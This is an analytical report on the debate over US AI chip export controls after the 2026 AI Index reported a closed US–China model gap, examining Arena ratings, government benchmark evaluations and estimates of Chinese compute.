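# The debate over US chip export controls after the 2026 AI Index reported a closed US–China gap

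## The 2026 AI Index finding and the export controls it was used to judge

Since October 2022, the United States has required exporters to get government permission before they send China the chips that train and run the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, or the machines that make those chips. Two administrations have tightened, loosened and rewritten these rules. In April 2026, researchers at Stanford University reported that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". People on every side of the long-running debate over the rules cited the finding, some as proof that the restrictions had failed. That same month, members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would extend the restrictions to makers of chipmaking machines in allied countries.

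### What Stanford reported

The AI Index is a yearly statistical survey by the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which has tracked the field since 2017. The ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, came out in the week of 13 April 2026. Its statement that the gap has closed is the second of fifteen "top takeaways" at the front. As evidence, the report says that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and by March 2026 the top model from the American company Anthropic led by 2.7%. That percentage is based on Arena scores, which are chess-style ratings calculated from people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The institute's own summary, Lynch's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), is slightly more cautious, saying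 that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead".

The survey also covers many things besides model performance, and on those the two countries are far apart, with the US leading on some and China on others. The robot figures below come from *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), a Fortune article on the survey, and the rest are Stanford's.

| Measure | United States | China |
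|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 59 | 35 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn |
| Data centres, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 |
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Share of citations to AI publications, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Papers among the year's 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% |
| Share of later patents' citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 51.9% | 29.8% |
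| Industrial robots installed in a year | 34,200 | over 295,000 |

Most of these counts have limitations. "Notable" models are ones that Epoch AI, a research group, picks by hand because they advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations. Epoch keeps adding to the list, which probably explains why Rogelberg reported 50 American and 30 Chinese models in mid-April while the current edition, drawn from a snapshot of 22 April, has 59 and 35. The investment row leaves out public money. Lynch points to China's government guidance funds, state-run investment vehicles that put an estimated $912 billion into all industries, including AI, between 2000 and 2023. The researchers could not identify a country for 39% of the 2024 publications. Inventors everywhere tend to cite patents from their own country, so the American lead in patent citations partly reflects how much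 Americans cite one another.

### How the controls work

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. BIS can approve a licence application, refuse it or approve it with conditions. A control's strictness depends heavily on BIS's policy for reviewing applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the exporter shows an exceptional reason, while case-by-case review gives the exporter a real chance of approval.

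BIS also controls sales by buyer. Sending controlled American goods to a foreign organisation on its Entity List requires a licence, and Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, has been on the list since 2019. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software. Without this rule, the chip controls would have little reach, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, including those that American firms design.

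Controls on chips keep finished processors from reaching China. They take effect quickly, but officials have to set a performance threshold, and designers can then build chips that fall just under it. Controls on chipmaking tools target China's capacity to make its own chips. A chip factory needs machines to print, etch, coat and inspect its wafers, as well as spare parts and visiting engineers to keep those machines running for years. Refusing the tools limits how many good chips Chinese factories can add to those China already has, though the effect may take years to show. The tool controls also depend more on other governments, since ASML, the leading maker of the machines that print chip patterns, is Dutch.

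Both kinds of control are meant to restrict compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models. In training, chips pass huge quantities of data through a model and adjust its internal numbers step by step, often for months. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors and cites expert estimates that training a model could take millions by 2030. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. One answer uses very little energy, but according to Stanford HAI, the total for a widely used model can exceed the energy used in training within months. A country short of chips might therefore have weaker models, or good models but too little capacity to serve them to everyone who wants them.

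Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. A chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half. Stanford HAI estimated that chips from the major designers worldwide totaled 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with Nvidia supplying more than 60% and Huawei a small but growing share. The unit measures processing speed and ignores memory, which is important for inference. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, has low processing speed, but its memory bandwidth makes it useful for deploying AI at scale, as David Feith points out in a text arguing for tighter controls, published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.

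### From October 2022 to April 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS imposed licence requirements on advanced AI chips bound for China and on tools for making advanced chips there, with a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, which stayed within the limits.
- 17 October 2023: BIS redrew the limits to catch those two chips. Nvidia then designed the H20.
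- 2 December 2024: BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and to more types of chipmaking tools.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, which led many people to rethink where China stood in AI, as CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts.
- April 2025: the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20.
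- May 2025: the administration moved against the use of Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world, a step that UTS (2025), the University of Technology Sydney, described as a global ban.
- July 2025: the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for stronger controls on chipmaking tools and for pressure on allies to match them. In the same month the administration agreed to let H20 sales resume.
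- 8 December 2025: President Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a much faster Nvidia chip.
- 16 March 2026: the Commerce Department invited American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reads this as half of a two-track policy, the other half being a tiered review of chip exports.
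- April 2026: Stanford HAI published the Index, House members introduced the MATCH Act, and DeepSeek released its V4 model.

### The conclusions people drew

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in China, argues that the controls have failed. His *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington steadily added restrictions. If denying chips preserved a lead, the lead should at least have held. He also argues that a lead of a few months is worth little, because rivals soon reproduce any advance in software. The Chinese models launched around the 2026 Lunar New Year came within a few per cent of the American frontier at roughly a tenth of the price. In April, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies'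 models, were Chinese. Graylin grants that the controls on chipmaking have limited Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC in the near term, and that some controls might buy time in a war. In the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, Cheng's *Report affirms China's AI rise* (2026) called the Index's finding a turning point that ended a long-assumed American lead, reached despite a 23-fold disadvantage in investment.

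A harsher criticism is that the controls helped China build the industry they were meant to hold back. *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, published by the online outlet Dossier, explains the mechanism most fully. Nvidia's hold on its customers came as much from CUDA, the software platform on which engineers write and tune their programs, as from its chips. While Chinese companies could buy Nvidia chips, they had little reason to learn another platform. Once the controls cut them off, Huawei had a captive market, and the orders paid for better chips and for CANN, its rival to CUDA. DeepSeek's engineers tuned V4 for CANN before its release. Huawei now counts more than four million CANN developers and expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before. Lifting the controls would not bring the old customers back, because companies that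 have rebuilt their systems around Huawei's software would have to pay to rebuild them again. Governments in the Gulf or South-East Asia that start on Huawei equipment may stay with it for the same reason. On this reasoning, the H20 cutoff of April 2025 was an especially bad decision, because it took away a deliberately slowed chip that kept Chinese engineers working in CUDA.

Jordamøn (2026) writes in *Two Can Play at That Game*, a newsletter essay of 7 May, that after three and a half years of US restrictions, it was Beijing that was blocking the American chips Washington had spent that period deciding whether to sell.

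People who want tighter controls accept that the gap is narrow but argue that Chinese labs would be level or ahead if they had unlimited chips. Most of their case predates the Index. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued that the rules should not be relaxed because the compute needed for a leading training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a stock of chips big enough for a leading model today would cover less than 6% of the requirement two years later. A country that cannot make or buy good chips in very large numbers should therefore fall further behind each year, even if an early snapshot shows it close.

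In this view, the gap has stayed small because Chinese labs still get American technology despite the controls. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, a newsletter essay from late November, lists three American sources that the labs drew on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside China, and the answers of American models, which the labs used to train their own (distillation). If that is right, the small gap reflects how much American technology the labs obtained, and the remedy is to cut off their access. Feith complains that the administration has failed to carry out its own Action Plan and that its policy on chip sales has become less clear.

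Others reply that the test is mistaken, because the controls were never meant to stop Chinese models from improving. Chips limit how much AI a country can run, for how many users and for which military and industrial purposes, and a ranking of single answers from the best models doesn't measure any of that. Testimony by Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, lends this view some support, though he did not put it in those terms. He told a House committee on 16 April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people in every area, and that export controls and limited capital constrain Chinese labs' compute. Accounts of the controls' original purpose differ. Jordamøn writes that they rested on the premise that less hardware would mean less AI development, and CSIS likewise holds that they were always about advanced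 AI, with semiconductors as the means.

### Who has money at stake

Nvidia has the most obvious interest in looser rules. Kahn (2025) reports in *Trump's restrictions on Nvidia's China sales may not be enough* that after the H20 cutoff, the company told investors to expect a $5.5 billion charge. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since put its share of the Chinese market at zero; Dossier gives 66% for 2024. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board dismissed Huang in November 2026 and reinstated him 11 days later, citing "input from senior levels of the United States government", and that he then told Congress Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

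The toolmakers stand to lose especially from the MATCH Act. China's share of ASML's quarterly sales fell from more than a third in late 2025 to under a fifth in spring 2026, according to Dossier. The bill would also stop the American firms Lam Research and Applied Materials from servicing machines they have already sold. Controls on chips, however, could benefit Huawei, because Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia processors may order its Ascend chips instead.

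American AI labs compete with cheap Chinese models, so they benefit if Chinese developers are short of compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued publicly for tighter chip controls since January 2025. Graylin accuses the labs and their investors of promoting the idea of a decisive race with China because it brings them lighter regulation and government money, though he has spent much of his career building American companies' businesses in China. Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google both sit on the steering committee that leads the AI Index.

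## What the 2.7% gap measures

The 2.7% comes from Arena (formerly LMArena), a website where anyone can enter a prompt, get answers from two anonymous AI models, and vote for the better answer or a tie. Arena turns the votes into one rating per model, and Stanford HAI compared the best American rating with the best Chinese one. The figure therefore shows which model's answers people preferred. Chinese models are usually several months behind on tests that check whether a model solved a task, and the best-known independent index shows them losing ground since late October 2026.

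### From votes to ratings

Arena calculates all the ratings together, choosing the set that best predicts its votes. A win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one, and the calculation can rank two models that have never faced each other. Stanford HAI used the ratings with "style control", a statistical correction for people's tendency to favour long and heavily formatted answers.

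Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If the difference is d points, the usual chess formula gives the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win, with a tie counting as half a win:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With d at zero, each model gets half the votes. A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss, or 91%.

In February 2025, the best American model on Arena, OpenAI's o1, scored 1,405, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 1,400. A five-point lead corresponds to winning 50.7% of votes. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503, and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, scored 1,464. With a 39-point lead, people who saw one answer from each model would choose Claude's about 56% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

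The 2.7% lead is small, and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) calls the gap "2.7% and shrinking". The gap had shrunk a great deal since 2023, but it grew from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026. Stanford HAI says it fluctuated between near parity and low single digits over the same period.

The ratings also have statistical error. In early 2026, the top 15 models on Arena's text leaderboard spanned only about 46 points, and many of their margins of error overlapped. Stanford HAI gives the leading Claude model about 1,510 in one chart and 1,503 in another.

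### Why the percentage is arbitrary

Stanford HAI calculated the 2.7% gap by dividing the 39-point difference by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464. But the rating scale has no true zero. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing the predicted votes, because the formula uses only differences between ratings. The gap would then be 39/2,464, or 1.6%. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points instead, the gap would be 39/464, or 8.4%. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68°F and 50°F.

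Even dividing by a different model's rating changes the percentage. In March 2026, the best closed model led the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) by 49 points. Stanford HAI gives this lead as 3.3% in its list of highlights and as 3.4% a few pages later. The first figure is 49 divided by the closed model's rating (1,503), and the second is 49 divided by the open-weight model's rating (1,454).

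Percentages on this scale also make large gaps look modest. In May 2023, GPT-4 led Vicuna-13B, then the best open-weight model, by 174 points, which Stanford HAI expresses as 15.2%. By the formula, GPT-4 should have won 73% of the votes between them. The expected share of votes is the better number to quote because it doesn't depend on where the scale begins.

### Two figures that the coverage confused

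The Next Web reports that the gap fell to 2.7% from "17.5-31.6 percentage points in May 2023". The older numbers come from the 2025 edition of the AI Index, not from Arena, so the 2.7% does not continue the same series. That edition compared the countries' best models on four standard tests at the end of 2023. The American lead was 17.5 percentage points on MMLU (general knowledge), 13.5 on MMMU (questions with images), 24.3 on MATH (competition mathematics) and 31.6 on HumanEval (short programming exercises). A percentage point on these tests is one more correct answer per hundred questions, so readers don't need to understand rating scales to interpret it. By the end of 2024, the four gaps were 0.3, 8.1, 1.6 and 3.7 points, so most of the narrowing on those tests had happened more than a year before the 2026 edition came out.

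Stanford HAI also reports that the top four companies on Arena are within 25 points of each other. Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481) are all American, so this is not a tie between the US and China, though it can read like one next to the sentence on China. Alibaba was 54 points behind Anthropic and DeepSeek was 79 behind. At those gaps, Anthropic would be expected to win about 58% of votes against Alibaba and 61% against DeepSeek. ByteDance was closer than either, but Stanford HAI left it out of its chart comparing companies.

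### What can go wrong with votes and benchmarks

Visitors to Arena vote for the answer they prefer, and they often prefer a wrong one. Stanford HAI lists several known biases, including preferences for longer answers, certain styles and whichever answer comes first. Everyday prompts also limit how well the votes measure differences in ability. If two models both write a good birthday speech, the votes between them will split about evenly, even if one is much better at hard engineering problems that few visitors would think to ask about or be able to check.

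*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) is the most detailed criticism of Arena. It covered about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025, and found that a few large companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tried 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best result inflates scores even if all the versions are equally good. If a company tests ten equally good versions and each rating has a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average, which is more than a third of the American lead in March 2026.

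The study also found that Arena showed closed models to visitors more often and removed them less often, which gave their makers more data on what visitors ask and like. Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When Singh and colleagues added Arena conversations to a model's training, its win rate on a related test more than doubled. Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

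It is unclear whether the bias favors American or Chinese models. The main beneficiaries in the study were American, and most leading Chinese models are open-weight, which suggests that Arena may have inflated the scores of American models. But Dola-Seed is a closed model from a very large company, ByteDance, which may have been able to use the same advantages.

Stanford HAI has doubts about conventional benchmarks too. Models may have seen the test questions during training, which would inflate their scores. Many tests are now too easy to separate the best models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the top 15 models all score above 87%, within about four points of one another. Some questions are also faulty. Stanford HAI cites a review that found 42% invalid questions on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, though the label on Stanford HAI's chart suggests that this was the rate among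 50 questions already flagged as suspicious. Stanford HAI also takes companies' own reported results as accurate. This assumption matters a good deal for Chinese models, because an outside tester has checked some of them and found lower results.

### What the US government's tests found

The tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST has since changed the centre's abbreviation to CAISSI. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to evaluate advanced Chinese models. Like BIS, the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, so it is hardly neutral, but its methods offer some protection against bias. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) committed to its tests before seeing the results, ran the model on chips it rented with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and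 checked the set-up by reproducing one of the company's published scores.

CAISI combines different tests into one scale using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. A model's chance of succeeding at a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. Both are unknown, so CAISI estimates them by finding the values that best fit the full record of successes and failures. It gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

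On this scale DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of just under 30. The scale works like Arena's, with a 400-point difference meaning ten times the odds of solving a task, so the two gaps can be compared. The 39 points on Arena mean the American model had 1.25-to-1 odds of winning a vote. The 199 points between V4 and the same Claude model mean Claude had about three times V4's odds of solving a given task, and GPT-5.5 had about 14 times. The comparison is rough because V4 and Dola-Seed are different models, but the choice of Chinese company is unlikely to explain a difference of that size.

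CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results put V4 roughly level with models released two months earlier. Both sets of results can be accurate, since they come from different tests.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) repeated the evaluation with a newer model from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI. The scores below are percentages from both evaluations.

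| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition maths | 100 | 97 | 99 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 90 | 91 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level science | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in public software | 81 | 74 | 75 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78 | 44 | 42 |
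| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 32 | 39 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | 79 | 46 | – |

The Chinese models are close behind on the first four tests and far behind on the rest. One reason is that the easier tests leave little room for a difference. GPT-5.5, for example, already scores 100 on a maths test. Another reason may be that some of the other tests are private. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and has never published it, and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks it used are not public either, so developers could not have trained on them. SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench both test software engineering, but the American lead over GLM-5.2 is 6 points on the public test and 36 on the private one. Secrecy is probably not the whole explanation, though, since the gap is also large on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

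*GLM-5.3*, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, gives a sympathetic explanation for high scores on public tests. It says Z.ai probably cares slightly more about these scores than OpenAI or Anthropic does, because rankings move its share price and help it raise money. It adds that many labs buy training data aimed at whichever benchmarks they are behind on.

### The lag in months

A lag in months is easier to picture than a difference in ratings. It is usually the time since the leading country first had a model as good as the follower's best model today. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. Yet cybersecurity is one of the areas where its scores were furthest below the best American ones. On ExploitBench, which tests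 whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. The difference was so large despite the short lag because American models had improved very quickly at hacking.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index and, like CAISI, estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results. It finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. This is hard to reconcile with Stanford HAI's statement that the two countries have repeatedly traded the lead. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, all from the last four months of 2025, each scored about 145. OpenAI's o3 had reached 147 that April, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November. Most margins of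 error are two or three points, though Qwen3-Max's is wider, so the Chinese models may have matched o3 but were clearly below Gemini 3 Pro.

CAISI reached a similar view of that period. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, but only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model and still behind the leading American models.

The lag seems to have shortened in the first half of 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This is a fair guide to China's position because the leading open-weight models have been Chinese. At the end of April, the three highest-scoring ones came from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

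Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, shows how much the answer depends on the test. The company published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) and that none covered cybersecurity, long documents or serious mathematics. The same analyst then worked out K3's lag from two independent indexes:

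- On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gave 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.
- On Epoch's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. K3's preliminary score was 155.5, against 160 for Fable 5.

On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old at the time.

These lags compare only models that companies have released. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but kept it from general release, and its staff had had access to a version since 24 February. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's score on Epoch's index at 161, well above K3's, though K3 arrived three months later. Counting models that American labs hold back would lengthen the lag. Chinese labs may hold models back too, but scaling01 argues that legal uncertainty over dangerous capabilities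 was keeping the strongest American models off the market.

### Narrower until summer, wider in autumn

July was probably the closest China has come to the US in 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports estimates by Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, that put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. K3 then took first place in Arena's code ranking, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a note the risk analysis firm RANE (2026) published the day after the launch. It also came third on the Artificial Analysis index.

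K3 did well on at least one private test, too. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a set of realistic office tasks in which models search through thousands of files and produce documents such as spreadsheets. The files are secret, so K3 could not have trained on them, and it still came second with 1,543 points to Fable 5's 1,574. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, had scored 727 points lower. This is good evidence that the Chinese gains of early summer did not come only from training for public tests.

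K3 was much further behind the leading American models at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave K3 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the leading American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an American average of 76.2%. In a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

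Z.ai reported progress here a few weeks later. According to company figures in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored the top American models on CyberGym, a test about software vulnerabilities, with 84.5% to 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. But it scored 54.4% at building working attacks, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) still put the gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". That cannot be the lowest gap on Arena, where Stanford HAI put the February 2025 gap at 0.4%.

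American companies then released several new models in quick succession, and Artificial Analysis made its index harder in late October. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a column by a Chinese AI entrepreneur, gives the early December ranking: Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 65, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon had 62 each, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was twelfth with 47. No Chinese model was in the top ten. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the previous version of the index.

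The new test may account for some of that fall. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, compares the 18-point gap of December with a 4-point gap in January, but the two numbers come from different versions of the index and do not belong in one series. The revision raised the weight of unpublished questions to 60% and that of complex agent tasks to 55%, and both changes work against Chinese models. Within the new version, Huxiu reports a gap of 12 points shortly after the revision and 18 a little over a month later, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. The gap therefore grew by half in November with no change to the test.

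The new version exposed weaknesses in scientific research and software engineering, the kind of long, practical work on which CAISI had also found large gaps in the spring. One month is a short period, and one strong Chinese release could reverse much of the movement, as K3 did in July. In video generation, which the index does not cover, 祁 still counts ByteDance's Seedance among the world's leading models.

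Chinese models' price advantage has shrunk as well. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that an average task cost $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.32 with GLM-5.2 and $0.94 with K3, against $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol. By December, according to Huxiu, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task and scored 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57.

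## How China's models came close with fewer chips

Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, although Chinese companies have only a fifth to a sixteenth as much computing power. Critics of the export controls infer that chips can't matter much. But a developer can make up for missing chips in several ways, some of which draw on American companies' work, and a shortage can do harm for a long time before it affects the ranking of the best models.

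### What developers use chips for

The best-known use of compute is the training run. More compute allows a larger model or more training data, but each further step in quality takes several times as much compute as the last. A lab with half its rival's compute therefore gets a model that is only a little worse.

Before a large training run, researchers use small models to test ideas such as a change to the architecture or a different mix of data. Most ideas fail. A lab short of chips has to test fewer ideas, or test them at a scale so small that the results may not carry over to the full model.

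Developers also use models to produce training material. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a maths or programming problem, a program checks the answers, and training favours whatever led to the correct ones. Every attempt uses compute, including the failed ones. Serving users also takes compute, and the amount grows with the model's popularity and the length of the tasks users give it.

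Users are usually the first to notice a chip shortage, because the company has to slow its service, limit it or turn customers away. The company's best model probably suffers last. It attracts customers and investors, so managers have good reason to protect its training run and save chips elsewhere. The company may also run fewer experiments. Outsiders have almost no way to see this loss, because they don't know what those experiments would have found, but it may lead to weaker models a year or two later.

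### How much compute each country has

Estimates of China's compute differ mainly in what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides the chips each large designer has sold among their buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own research on data centres. By this count, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents, and their share had been falling. Five American companies owned over 70%, and Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei.

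*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, tries to count all the compute available to China. Its total is 2.8 million: about 460,000 in legally imported chips, 904,000 in Chinese-made ones, and the rest, slightly more than half, in smuggled or rented ones. For the smuggled and rented chips, the author ran 200,000 simulations, each of which drew every uncertain number at random from a plausible range and added up the result, to see how much the totals varied. The 90% range for the whole estimate is 1.8 to 4.8 million.

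A second writer for the newsletter estimated how much compute China would need to train its models and answer its users, and also arrived at 2.8 million. Neither had seen the other's number. But ChinaTalk's *A Demand-Side Analysis* warns that this method involves more guesswork and that both totals could be wrong and match by chance. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to calculations with 16-bit numbers, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China, but half as many if it refers to 8-bit numbers.

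The newest count comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls. In October, IFP put China's compute from all sources at 4.6 million and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews (2026). Some of the rise from 2.8 million is real growth, and some may come from different assumptions. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a 2 December note from the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies.

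| Estimate | Chinese compute included | H100-equivalents | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips owned, from three designers | About 1m | 14 to 1 |
| ChinaTalk | All sources | 2.8m (1.8–4.8m) | 5 to 1 (3–8 to 1) |
| Rhodium Group, December 2026 | All sources | – | 6 to 1 |
| IFP, October 2026 | All sources | 4.6m | 16 to 1, for training |

The first two leads come from dividing the five American companies' 14 million H100-equivalents by the Chinese total. They are approximate, partly because Chinese companies rent some of those same chips. IFP's ratio is the highest, probably because it covers only training compute.

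National totals also don't show how thinly China's chips are spread among companies. *A big lesson of my China visit*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. China's compute is divided among Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and many others.

### How far behind China should be

A rough calculation, based on the 4.2-fold yearly growth in leading training runs that the Council on Foreign Relations reported, shows how much there is to explain. If compute alone determined quality, a country whose rival had R times as much would trail by this many years:

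ln R / ln 4.2

An American compute lead of 5 to 1 would imply a lag of 13 months, and a lead of 16 to 1 would imply 23 months. Epoch AI puts the average lag at seven months, which would fit a lead of only 2.3 to 1. Other factors have therefore helped Chinese labs about as much as a two- to seven-fold increase in compute would have. This is a crude estimate, because a country's total compute doesn't determine how much one lab puts into its largest training run.

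### Getting more out of each chip

The best-known efficiency figures come from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underlying R1. The company trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in under two months. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.6 million, assuming a rental rate of $2 per chip-hour. It later put the cost of the additional training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000.

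The $5.6 million covers one training run, though many people took it for the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek's report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the chips and the cost of serving users. The figure is good evidence that the training run was cheap, but one can infer little from it about how many chips a company needs to design such a run or to offer the finished model to millions of people.

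Much of the saving came from a design called a mixture of experts. The model consists of many smaller networks, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it does about as much calculation per token as a model one-eighteenth its size. All 671 billion still have to fit in memory, so the design saves more processing than memory.

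Other methods reduce the computation needed for long texts. A standard model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this part of the computation. DeepSeek's "sparse attention" compares each new token with only a selection of earlier ones. Moonshot combines ordinary attention with a kind whose computation grows in proportion to length, which lets its models handle up to a million tokens, as Chan told the House committee.

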